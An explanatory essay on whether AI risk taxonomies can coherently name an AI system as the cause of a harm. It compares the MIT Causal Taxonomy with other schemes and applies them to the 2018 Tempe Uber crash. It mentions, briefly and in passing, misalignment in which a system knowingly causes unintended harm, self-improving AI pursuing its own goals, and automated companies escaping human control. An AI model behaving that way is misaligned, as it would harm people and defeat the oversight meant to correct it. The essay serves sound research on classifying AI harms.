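# Can AI risk taxonomies coherently name the AI as the cause of a harm?

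## What do these taxonomies ask a coder to decide?

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting possible harms from artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and regulators use these taxonomies to compare lists of risks that different authors have worded differently, and to see which risks come up often and which rarely. Many taxonomies sort risks by the kind of harm, such as discrimination or fraud. Some sort by cause, so a coder (the person or language model that assigns the labels) must decide whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, and whether anyone intended it. The best-known causal taxonomy is the Causal Taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain.

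Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) used the risk description "AI is trained with incomplete data" as an example while designing the scheme they present in *The AI Risk Repository*. Its Causal Taxonomy requires a coder to label each description's entity, intent and timing. Timing is easy, since training comes before deployment. Intent looks like "unintentional", although the description doesn't rule out a developer who knew about the gaps and carried on. Entity is the hardest to label because the coder may pick only one option. People chose the data, which suggests "human", but any harm will reach people through what the trained system does, which suggests "AI".

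### Risk, hazard, harm and incident

The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), written by a committee of that professional association, lists seven acceptable definitions of risk. Slattery and colleagues use the plainest in the Repository, where a risk is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. Harm is physical or psychological injury or damage. A risk source is any element, such as an action, a component, a system or an event, that can give rise to particular consequences "alone or in combination with other elements", and a hazard is a risk source whose possible consequences are harmful. By these definitions, the incomplete data set, the model that learned from it and the decision to release the model are all hazards that bear on the same harm, and the glossary gives no reason to choose one over the others.

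An incident is an event that has already happened, in which an AI system was involved in harm or near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks such events through the news, but its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "AI incident" for events with actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. The OECD's hazard is therefore an event, whereas the risk analysts use the word for a source of harm. The OECD definition of an incident also covers harm to which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", so someone can recognise an incident without settling who or what caused the harm.

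A taxonomy is useful because it lets people count similar items together. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the design of the categories determines how far anyone can combine records across systems, jurisdictions and periods. They also see no harm in having several taxonomies, since one may classify why an event occurred and another what damage it did. But within a single taxonomy, the counts are meaningful only if a label means the same thing on every item that carries it, and the entity label may not.

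### From Yampolskiy's pathways to the Causal Taxonomy

The choice between human and AI traces back to *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, a short paper that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy posted in 2015 and published at a workshop the following year. It sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight pathways by combining two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes.

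Three of the causes are external to the system. "On purpose" covers weapons designers, saboteurs and hackers, such as one who flips a sign in a system's objective so that software meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases. "By mistake" covers bugs, misaligned goals and commands that the user did not think through. "Environment" covers a few unusual cases, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware or an AI extracted from an extraterrestrial signal. The only internal cause is "independently", which Yampolskiy defines as self-modification originating in the system itself. His main examples are systems that repeatedly improve themselves until they pursue goals of their own.

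Yampolskiy's standard for calling the AI the cause is demanding. He classifies a dangerous AI by where its dangerous property came from, so he puts an AI that kills people to protect itself under "by mistake", which is one of the external causes. He does not apply the standard consistently. He lists a system that picked up swearing from bad data under "independently", although people supplied the data. He concedes that most of the problems he lists would fit several categories and that he put each where he thought it was most likely to occur. He was more interested in AI that people make malevolent on purpose, which he considered the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against.

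Slattery and colleagues turned these pathways into a coding scheme using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013) explain in *"Best fit" framework synthesis* that reviewers take a published model, reduce it to a list of themes and code their evidence against the list. Reviewers interpret afresh only the evidence that does not fit, and develop new themes from it. In a worked example on employees' views of workplace stop-smoking programmes, Carroll and colleagues found three equally relevant models of health behaviour and merged them because they had no grounds for preferring one. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, thought the method especially suitable for urgent policy questions, when people want a fuller synthesis but also need a quick answer.

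The MIT team started from a single framework, Yampolskiy's, because it was often cited by other researchers, simple and comprehensive, and had adequate definitions. They acknowledge that a starting framework influences everything coded afterwards. Yampolskiy was asking how a machine became dangerous, but the team needed to sort risks of every kind for the Repository, including job losses, pollution and weak regulation, which can arise without a machine becoming dangerous.

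The adaptation took three rounds, which explain much about the finished labels. The team first split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two fields, one for cause (internal, external, both or unclear) and one for intent. This draft gave "AI is trained with incomplete data" as an example of an *external* cause. Three of the authors then tried the draft on a set of risks and could not work out how far "cause" extended, since it seemed to include intent, timing and much else. They had mostly been recording the focal actor in each description, so they renamed the field "actor" and gave it the levels AI, human, other and ambiguous. In the second round, two authors cut every field to three levels. In the third, four experts and prospective users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confuses AI agents with AI tools, since guns are not actors even though people kill with them. The team then renamed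 the field "entity".

The coders dropped "cause" as a heading because they found it too broad to apply, but the word reappears in the definitions of the levels underneath. Those definitions also keep "decision or action", which seems hard to reconcile with the objection about guns.

Replacing "internal" with "AI" also moved the boundary. In the supplement to their paper, Slattery and colleagues list "choosing poor training data" among the human actions that give a risk the human label. A few lines later, an example of an unintentional risk is an AI system "inadvertently developing biases due to incomplete training data". These could describe the same events, the first with a person as the grammatical subject and the second with a system. The draft scheme would have classed both as external.

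### The levels and the results

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) published the finished taxonomy in *The AI risk repository*, which appeared in the journal *Patterns* on March 30, 2026. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and gave causal labels to 1,480 of them. Each coded risk has exactly one label for entity, one for intent and one for timing. The shares below come from the supplementary tables; some figures in the main text differ by a percentage point.

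| Field | Level | When it applies | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans caused the risk | 38% |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system caused the risk | 42% |
| Entity | Other | Something else caused it, or the cause is ambiguous | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
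| Intent | Other | The description does not clearly specify intent | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | 13% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
| Timing | Other | The description does not clearly specify a time | 25% |

When Slattery and colleagues cross the three fields, the most common combination is human, intentional and post-deployment, at 18% of the risks, in which a person misuses a system that works. The second, at 14%, is AI, unintentional and post-deployment, in which a system goes wrong in use. AI-caused risks after deployment with no clear intent follow at 9%, and risks with "other" in all three fields at 8%. Only 5% are risks that an AI brings about intentionally after deployment, though the definition of "intentional" doesn't specify whose goal the outcome has to serve.

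The split between human and AI labels closely follows the subject matter. Coders gave the human label to 81% of the risks about fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the AI label to 87% of those about false or misleading information. For unfair discrimination, they labelled 71% AI and 13% human. It is easy to see why coders would agree on cases like fraud, but environmental harm is more puzzling. AI is again the most common label, at 46% against 29% for humans, even though most of this harm comes from the energy and materials behind data centres, and using these is hardly a decision or action by the models running there. The most likely explanation is the grammar of the risk descriptions. One in the database begins "Generative models are known for their substantial energy requirements", and a coder who follows the wording closely may well take the models to be the entity causing the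 harm.

The 42% is a share of the risks extracted from documents, not a measure of how often AI systems cause harm. Each extracted risk counts once, however severe, and a document that lists fifty risks weighs more than one that lists five. The first version of the Repository, from 2024, held 777 risks from 43 documents, and 51% of the risks carried the AI label and 34% the human one. The AI share then fell by nine points as the collection grew by 31 documents, which could happen without any change in AI systems.

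### Caused, presented as the cause, or responsible

The paper's main table places a risk under "AI" if it "is caused by" a decision or action of an AI system. The supplement instead defines the entity label by which entity, if any, is "presented as the main cause". The second wording matches what the coders did. They worked from what the source authors had written and tried not to impose interpretations or infer intentions. However, most people will meet the first wording. On the Repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the AI level as "due to a decision or action made by an AI system" and does not mention presentation.

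A third wording appears outside the paper, in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harms and near harms. The database uses the MIT labels and introduces the field as "the entity responsible for the risk", then gives the full "presented as the main cause" definition further down the same page. The paper's supplement already uses similar wording where Slattery and colleagues discuss why only 60% of privacy risks have the AI label. They take this as a sign that the literature is less consistent about "who is responsible for privacy risks".

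The three wordings make different claims, and a coder would check each in a different way. Suppose a company turns off a safety filter to save money, and a news story then reports that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. A coder can confirm from the text alone that the story presents the AI as the main cause. Whether the chatbot caused the harm depends on facts the story may not contain, such as what the chatbot would have answered with the filter on. Most people would hold the company responsible. A coder could therefore answer "AI" when asked what the story presents as the main cause and "human" when asked who is responsible, without contradiction, but someone who sees only the label in a spreadsheet can't tell which question the coder answered.

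"Responsible" often just means "caused", as when a frost is responsible for a burst pipe, and the database's one-line summary may use the word that way. That reading fits *Astra* (2026) less well. This more recent scheme has its own causal taxonomy of timing, entity and intent, with a "Stakeholder/Entity" field for identifying the entity "responsible for the risk". *Astra* treats the AI system as the responsible stakeholder when a failure is intrinsic to the design, for example because a product has been poorly adapted to local conditions, and the end user as responsible when somebody makes a deepfake. In the first example the label goes to the product, even though people design and adapt products.

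### What ends up in "other"

The official definition of the entity level "other" is broad, and the coding rules make it broader. Slattery and colleagues coded any risk that was relevant to more than one level of a field as "other". A risk can therefore get this label because a human and an AI system produce the harm together, because either might produce it alone, because something else causes it, or because the author never named a cause. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a warning that the complex software toolchain behind language models could bring threats to the models, which they coded as "other" because humans or AI could exploit the toolchain.

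The early draft kept some of these apart. It had one code for "both", with the example "AI is programmed to seek independence and starts recursive self-improvement", and another for "unclear", with the example "AI becomes dangerous". In the finished scheme, both examples belong under the same label, although the first specifies two contributing factors and the second gives none. The coders had noticed a similar problem in their first round, when "ambiguous" covered both vague descriptions and risks about something other than humans or AI (one source paper mentions aliens), and they separated the two. The separation was dropped a round later, on the grounds that most clearly specified risks fit one of two main levels and that three levels would be simpler.

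That is reasonable for the risks that do fit. But 20% of the 1,480 risks, roughly 300, do not, and the labels don't show how many of those involve joint causation. Finding out would require coding the quoted passages again. This loss of information matters most where human and machine contributions are hardest to separate. Half of the risks about the loss of human agency and autonomy have the entity label "other". In typical cases, people hand a decision to a system and the system makes it, which sounds like joint causation. The coders may have thought so too, but they would have given a vague sentence the same label.

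Intent and timing have the same defect. A privacy violation that could be deliberate or accidental is coded "other" for intent, and so are descriptions with no stated intent. A harm that occurs both before and after deployment, such as the energy use of training and running a model, is coded "other" for timing, and so are descriptions with no stated timing.

### From described risks to actual incidents

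Slattery and colleagues built the scheme to record how authors describe things that might happen, but it is now also used to classify things that have happened. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that passes all the reports on an incident to a language model, which summarises the event, identifies the harms and assigns labels from the MIT taxonomies with a short justification for each. This work grew into the AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 reported incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The wording has also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the taxonomies as together capturing, among other things, "what caused the harm".

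Sidhu and colleagues count this transfer, from forward-looking risk categories to records of events, among the field's open problems. Part of the difficulty is logical, because a risk description covers a class of possible events. "AI may have unfair bias against some groups" could come true through malice or carelessness, so a coder is right not to choose between them. An incident, however, happened once and in one way. If its entity label stays open, either the reports don't make clear who or what caused it, or more than one party contributed.

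In the AI Incident Database, the entity label is "AI" for 699 incidents, "human" for 281 and "other" for 8. "Other" therefore accounts for less than 1% of incidents, compared with 20% of the risks in the Repository. The Repository's rule about multiple levels might suggest a higher share, since incident reports often mention a user, a company and a system together. Reports of real events may simply be more specific than entries in a list of risks. But the entity definition printed in the database omits the instruction to label joint cases "other", and the MIT team required its models to select a single category. It seems likely that many incidents with several contributing causes are labelled "AI" or "human".

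For a risk in the Repository, "presented as the main cause" means presented by the researchers who wrote the source document, but for an incident it can only mean presented by journalists and the members of the public who submit reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* nevertheless treats the labels as a record of events, and its summary of trends shows the shares of human-caused and intentional incidents rising every year since 2021. Perhaps more people did set out to do harm with AI, and the same summary offers some support for this. Incidents with systems that generate video, voices or images have multiplied since 2022 and now make up around half of all reports, and many misuses of those systems, such as voice-cloning scams, are deliberate. But reporting is voluntary, and the shares would also have risen if reporters had grown used to deepfakes and begun to name the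 people behind them.

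## Does the answer change when other causes are on the list?

The entity label's options are "human", "AI" and "other", with no separate option for a company, a government or a competitive market. Suppose a bank's scoring model rejects qualified applicants. A coder can choose "human" to represent the bank, "AI" to represent the model and leave the bank out, or "other" because both contributed. Other taxonomies give coders different lists of causes, and the share of harm attributed to AI changes with the list.

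### The rival lists

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea of a structural risk. Analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this draws attention to the last step before the harm, which is a person's misuse or a system's misbehaviour. They wanted analysts to also examine structure, meaning how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how competition and incentives shape the technology. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one account, which is still debated, this helped bring about the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

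They explain the difference by what someone would have to change to reduce the risk. For misuse, that is a malicious person's motives or access, and for accidents, it is an engineer's competence, patience or caution. A risk is structural when changing any one agent would barely affect it. They don't include the AI system among the agents to be improved, even for accidents. Their "accident" category therefore covers much of what MIT coders would label "AI", but they trace those harms to the engineer.

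*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to whole societies by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. If no unified group is accountable, the harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group, the next questions are whether it expected a major impact on society (if not, "bigger than expected"), whether it expected a substantial risk (if not, "worse than expected"), and whether it intended harm (if not, "wilful indifference"). Intended harms are then divided into criminal and state weaponisation. The format comes from fault tree analysis in safety engineering, where the branches at each step cover every possibility, so every case has a category. Critch and Russell admit that being exhaustive is not worth much by itself, since harms could also be sorted exhaustively by whether the day of the month is a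 prime number. But they still criticise Yampolskiy's pathways for not being exhaustive, because the pathways assume that a system's creators share one intention.

No branch of the tree ends with the AI as the accountable party. Critch and Russell imagine a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade with one another until they deplete the farmland and drinking water that people need. The companies have objectives that are misaligned with human well-being, and people lost control of the companies long ago. Critch and Russell still classify the story as diffusion of responsibility, because no single creator is accountable for the web. A coder who had to choose between human, AI and "other" might well choose AI. This difference matters in practice because *TASRA* is one of the documents from which Slattery and colleagues extracted risks for the Repository.

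At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks by the kind of mitigation that would help, which depends largely on which actor, if any, has bad intent. They describe four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, so that it includes a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct.
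- **Mistakes:** the system's outputs directly cause harm, but the system did not know that they would. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

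Shah and colleagues say that their list of risk areas is "not a categorization" because the areas overlap and leave gaps. One gap concerns careless developers. If a company skips a test and its product then harms someone, the harm is not misuse, because no user has acted against the developer's intent. It is also not a structural risk if a more careful manager would have prevented it. The nearest area is mistakes, but the definition of that area has the AI system as its subject and does not mention the company.

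Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, come closest to MIT's question, because they ask who or what bears "primary responsibility". Their answers are people who deliberately use AI for harm (misuse), AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human intentions (misalignment), and the combined effects of many actors and systems (systemic risk). They treat accidents, corporate indifference and races between developers separately, as "risk amplifiers" that make all the other risks more likely and more severe. Under this scheme, a company that means no harm but ignores a known danger can amplify a risk, but it can be its primary cause only if its conduct counts as part of a systemic effect. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that most real risks combine several of their categories, and they offer the scheme mainly as an aid to explanation.

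*Astra* instead attributes more of the cause to the AI system through a rule of thumb that counts a harm as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. Malicious deepfakes pass this test because stronger safeguards might have stopped the user, and *Astra* gives their root cause as a design deficiency. Yet its causal taxonomy treats the end user as the responsible party for a deepfake. The two statements are compatible if one is about remedies and the other about blame, but a coder counting AI-caused harms would get very different totals depending on which one they followed.

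### What coders choose when organisations are an option

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents by researchers at the University of Waterloo, includes organisations in its list of causes. The researchers used reports from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Two of them coded the reports independently in weekly batches and met after each batch to resolve disagreements. They recorded causes separately from responsible entities and allowed several of each per incident.

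| Kind of cause | Main examples | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | No informed consent, breach of legal standards, weak data protection, no fail-safe measures, poor business ethics | 117 | 58% |
| Human | Abuse of AI tools, too much trust in AI, too little trust in AI, malicious employees | 69 | 34% |
| AI technical | Hallucination, malfunction, misidentification, bias | 25 | 12% |
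| Developer | Functions that are invasive or unethical by design | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | Legal loopholes, official use of AI to sway opinion | 8 | 4% |
| No information | Report gives no cause | 15 | 7% |

The Waterloo figure of 12% is a share of reported events, whereas the MIT Repository's 42% is a share of published risk descriptions, so the two are not directly comparable. The selection of incidents also favours organisational causes, because many privacy incidents consist of a company using people's data without permission, sometimes before any model has produced an output. An incident can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%, and the organisations' 58% does not reduce the AI's share.

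The AI Incident Database allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it also records events, and 71% of its incidents carry the AI label. It covers many kinds of incident besides privacy and ethics, which probably explains part of the gap between 71% and 12%. The use of multiple labels can't explain the gap, because a coder who may list several causes can add a technical one without dropping an organisational one. That should raise the AI's share, if it changes it at all.

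In the Waterloo figures, coders who had an organisational option chose it more often than any other. The Waterloo researchers criticise schemes such as MIT's as incomplete and too broad, because those schemes do not separate algorithms, developers and the organisations that adopt AI.

Letting coders list several causes changed little for most incidents. The five kinds of cause account for 229 labels on the 187 incidents with a known cause. If each incident counts once per kind, no more than 42 of them had more than one kind of cause. Where coders did list several, they recorded more of what happened. In one incident, a facial recognition system mistook a woman for a banned shoplifter, and she was told to leave the store although she had shown three forms of photo identification. The Waterloo researchers cite the case as an example of both misidentification by the system and people trusting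 AI too much. A coder limited to one entity label would have had to drop one of these causes or choose "other".

Longer lists have their own boundary problems. Developers' decisions account for only 5% of causes, although the companies that develop AI, together with their partners, are the largest group of *responsible entities* in the same study. This is because when a developer uses data without consent or writes a vague privacy policy, the cause is classed as "organisational". Bias counts as an AI technical cause even when it comes from training data that people chose. "Too little trust in AI" includes the opposition of more than 56,000 parents to AI textbooks in South Korea, so a product's critics are listed among the causes of the incident.

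Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, drew on the same repository and on the AI Incident Database, and kept the 499 incidents with systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They coded each for the type of output, the people harmed, the harm and the "sociotechnical failure modes", meaning the ways a system, its creators or users, or the surrounding social structures bring about harm. Their starting list of failure modes combined an earlier taxonomy of engineering failures with ideas prompted by the MIT scheme, whose causal factors they consider coarse-grained. So many incidents involved the conduct of users that they had to add new failure modes for it. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus.

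They ended up with 14 failure modes in four groups. Failures in the use of a system were by far the most common, with 301 occurrences, 198 of them malicious use. Failures in development and evaluation, which include most of what people would call the AI going wrong, had 118 occurrences, 56 of them hallucinations. Design failures had 112 and release failures only 9. Several modes could apply to one incident, so these numbers also add up to more than the number of incidents.

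This list has no organisational group, so organisations' conduct appears under other headings. Collecting people's data for training without their consent is an organisational cause in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails*. Li and colleagues put it under "problematic data collection and use", a failure of design with 86 occurrences. Someone who read only the group names would think one study had found careless companies and the other badly designed systems. The Waterloo researchers also list the lack of AI policies on social media platforms as a cause of deepfake incidents. Li and colleagues classify these incidents mostly as malicious use, because they looked for the issue that contributed "most proximally" to the harm. One of their guiding questions was whether the most proximal source was primarily human or technical, and a platform that fails to remove a video is rarely the most proximal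 source.

Even so, Li and colleagues found that some harms had more than one necessary cause. They judged that when lawyers filed court documents with invented precedents, the harm required both the system's hallucination and the user's failure to check. They also found that hallucination was a prevalent failure for systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common for every other type of output. A database with more text incidents will therefore tend to show more failures by the AI, whatever list its coders use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reporting also distorts the data, because deepfakes attract attention while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in their own data or safeguards.

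### The Tempe crash

Applying all the schemes to one event removes the differences between samples. On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

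The automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each change discarded the record of her earlier positions, so the system could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Its design also did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally met such pedestrians.

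The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car swerve or brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

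The operator was supposed to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up roughly one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to the NTSB's analysis, an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings, and it had recently gone from two operators per car to one. Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of such tests before they began. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement.

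The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works) as contributing factors. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as factors. The NTSB did not list the driving system as a cause, and its findings treat the system's failures as limitations that Uber should have anticipated and managed.

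Other people had chosen other causes. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the collision would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg came out of the shadows (Fortune, 2018). NTSB investigators later observed the site at night and found that the streetlights lit the road well enough. Nine months before the NTSB finished its report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recalled that commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but they themselves pointed to engineers who had turned off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

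Applying each scheme's definitions to the NTSB's facts gives the following labels.

| Scheme | Question for the coder | Label for the Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues | Is the main cause a human, an AI or something else? | "Human" from the NTSB's probable cause; "AI" from a news story that blames the car; "other" if several causes count |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Is it misuse, an accident or a matter of structure? | Accident at first sight, with structural causes behind it |
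| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable, and what did they expect and intend? | By analogy, "worse than expected" or wilful indifference |
| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, has bad intent? | Mistake |
| Grey and Segerie | Who or what bears primary responsibility? | No clear fit; misalignment on a broad reading, amplified by accident and indifference |
| *Astra* | Could a new version of the AI mitigate the risk? | AI safety risk |
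| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* | Which causes contributed? | AI technical, human, organisational and governmental |
| NTSB | What was the probable cause, and what contributed? | The operator, with Uber, the pedestrian and Arizona contributing |

Some of these categories fit loosely. Critch and Russell wrote about society-scale harms, so a single death fits only by analogy. The choice between "worse than expected" and wilful indifference depends on what Uber believed. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so it knew of the danger, but it may have thought the operators were a sufficient safeguard. The Waterloo categories come from privacy and ethics incidents, but "over-trusting AI", "lack of AI fail-safe measures" and "legal loophole" describe the operator, Uber and Arizona fairly well. Even MIT's timing label, usually easy to assign, is awkward for a system still in development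 but already driving on a public road.

The label "structural" varies most between schemes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) use the crash to show why a structural perspective is needed. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues (2025) use, it was not a structural risk, because an attentive operator could have stopped the car, so changing one person's behaviour would probably have been enough. Dafoe co-wrote both papers. The definitions can be reconciled if the 2025 one applies to this crash and the 2019 one to crashes of this kind. A different operator might have saved Herzberg, but with one person watching a car that nearly always drove well, somebody else would probably have looked away on another night. The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which supports this reading.

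Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own argument for the structural label is weaker. They attribute the decisions to competition and career pressure, whereas the NTSB attributes them to radar interference and false alarms, though both accounts may be true. They also write that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. The NTSB's timeline complicates this. The system detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised a coming collision only at 1.2 seconds, so the failure of perception matters more than their account suggests.

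### Does the label only record the immediate actor?

A defender of the MIT scheme could reply that it leaves out organisations because a company always acts through its employees or its systems. If the entity label records whoever or whatever acted immediately before the harm, the scheme doesn't need a third option, and anyone interested in the company can look for it in another field. This rule would also be practical, since a one-sentence description of a risk is more likely to mention who acts last than who set the budget.

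But the MIT coders didn't follow this rule. They looked for the main cause, which need not be the latest one, and they counted a poor choice of training data as a human cause, although it can happen years before anyone is harmed. Their results don't fit the rule well either. They labeled most discrimination risks as caused by AI, yet when a bank rejects an applicant based on a model's score, the bank acts after the model.

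The rule would not have settled the Tempe case. The driving system was in control of the car, which suggests "AI", but the operator touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, so strictly speaking she was the last to act. Neither fact explains much about the crash, which happened because the system did not brake and the operator did not look up, and these omissions overlapped in time.

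The reply works better if "human" includes organisations, since companies consist of people. Counting the organisational, developer and governmental causes in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* as "human" still leaves the AI's share at 12% or less. So the lack of an organisational option inflates the AI's share only if coders who find no individual person in a description choose the system instead of the company behind it. The many AI labels on environmental harm suggest that this happens. Testing it would require the same coders to label the same incidents with and without an organisational option, which neither incident study attempted.

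Merging companies with individuals also hides differences that matter for prevention. The NTSB named the operator in its probable cause but addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the classification changed. A "human" label would cover both the operator with the phone and the managers who left her alone in the car, and it would not show that the software needed changing.

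A database can record the organisation without changing the entity label. The AI Incident Database's entry for the Tempe crash, *Incident 4*, lists Uber in a separate field as the alleged developer and deployer of the system that harmed Herzberg. Anyone who counts incidents by the MIT label alone will not see that field.

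## What does it mean to say that the AI caused a harm?

Coders using the schemes in the last section would label the Tempe crash differently even if they agreed on the facts in the NTSB report. One label may be right and the rest wrong, or the facts of a crash may not determine which of its causes should be labelled. Choosing between these possibilities requires an account of what it takes for one thing to cause another, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have produced several.

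### The but-for test

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant test of factual causation in the tort and criminal law of English-speaking countries. A court asks whether the victim would still have suffered the harm without the defendant's act. If so, the act usually does not count as a cause.

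The but-for test admits many causes. Elaine Herzberg would have lived if the operator had watched the road, or if she had stayed home that evening. Courts therefore add a second stage, called "proximate" or "legal" cause, to discard most of these causes. This stage has no clear definition, according to the encyclopedia, and many legal theorists regard it as a matter of policy rather than causation. A coder who has to name one main cause needs a similar second stage.

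The test also excludes some factors that clearly are causes. Tony Honoré's 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two huntsmen who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither is a but-for cause, yet hardly anyone would excuse both huntsmen. The test has a similar problem with preemption. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw breaks the bottle, but it fails the test because Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

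### Single events and kinds of event

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discussed a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Mackie concluded that what people call a cause is often one part of a set of conditions. The part is *insufficient* by itself but *necessary* to the set. The set is *unnecessary*, since other sets could produce the same result, but it is *sufficient*. He called such a part an INUS condition, after the initials of the italicized words. In his notation, a fire breaks out if and only if (AX or Y), where A is the short circuit, X is the other conditions it needs to start a fire, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start.

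On this account, experts who say that the short circuit caused *this* fire are claiming that A occurred, that X was in place, and that none of the alternatives in Y was complete. They don't have to know everything that X and Y contain. They also don't have to deny that the missing sprinkler was a cause, since Mackie's analysis allows a result to have more than one.

Mackie gave a similar analysis of general statements such as "eating sweets causes tooth decay". This statement is true even though some people eat sweets without getting tooth decay and others get it without eating sweets. It means only that eating sweets is a non-redundant part of at least one set of conditions that produces tooth decay in people.

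Risk taxonomies classify claims of this general kind, since each risk description covers a class of possible events. The label "AI" is almost always true if it means that an AI system's decisions are an INUS condition of the harm described. But the label "human" is then almost always true as well, because the Repository covers risks from developing or deploying AI, and people decide to do both. The choice between the two labels must therefore depend on something other than causation in Mackie's sense.

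Labelling an incident takes more evidence than labelling a risk. Sweets cause tooth decay, but a particular tooth may have decayed for another reason. Likewise, perception failures cause crashes, but showing that one caused the Tempe crash also requires showing that the other necessary conditions were present and that no separate set of conditions had already made the crash certain. So when the MIT team applies its risk labels to incidents, the label "AI" changes from a claim about what can happen to one about what did happen. Even if the coders made no mistakes, the share of risks labelled "AI" and the share of incidents labelled "AI" would measure different things.

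### Structural equations

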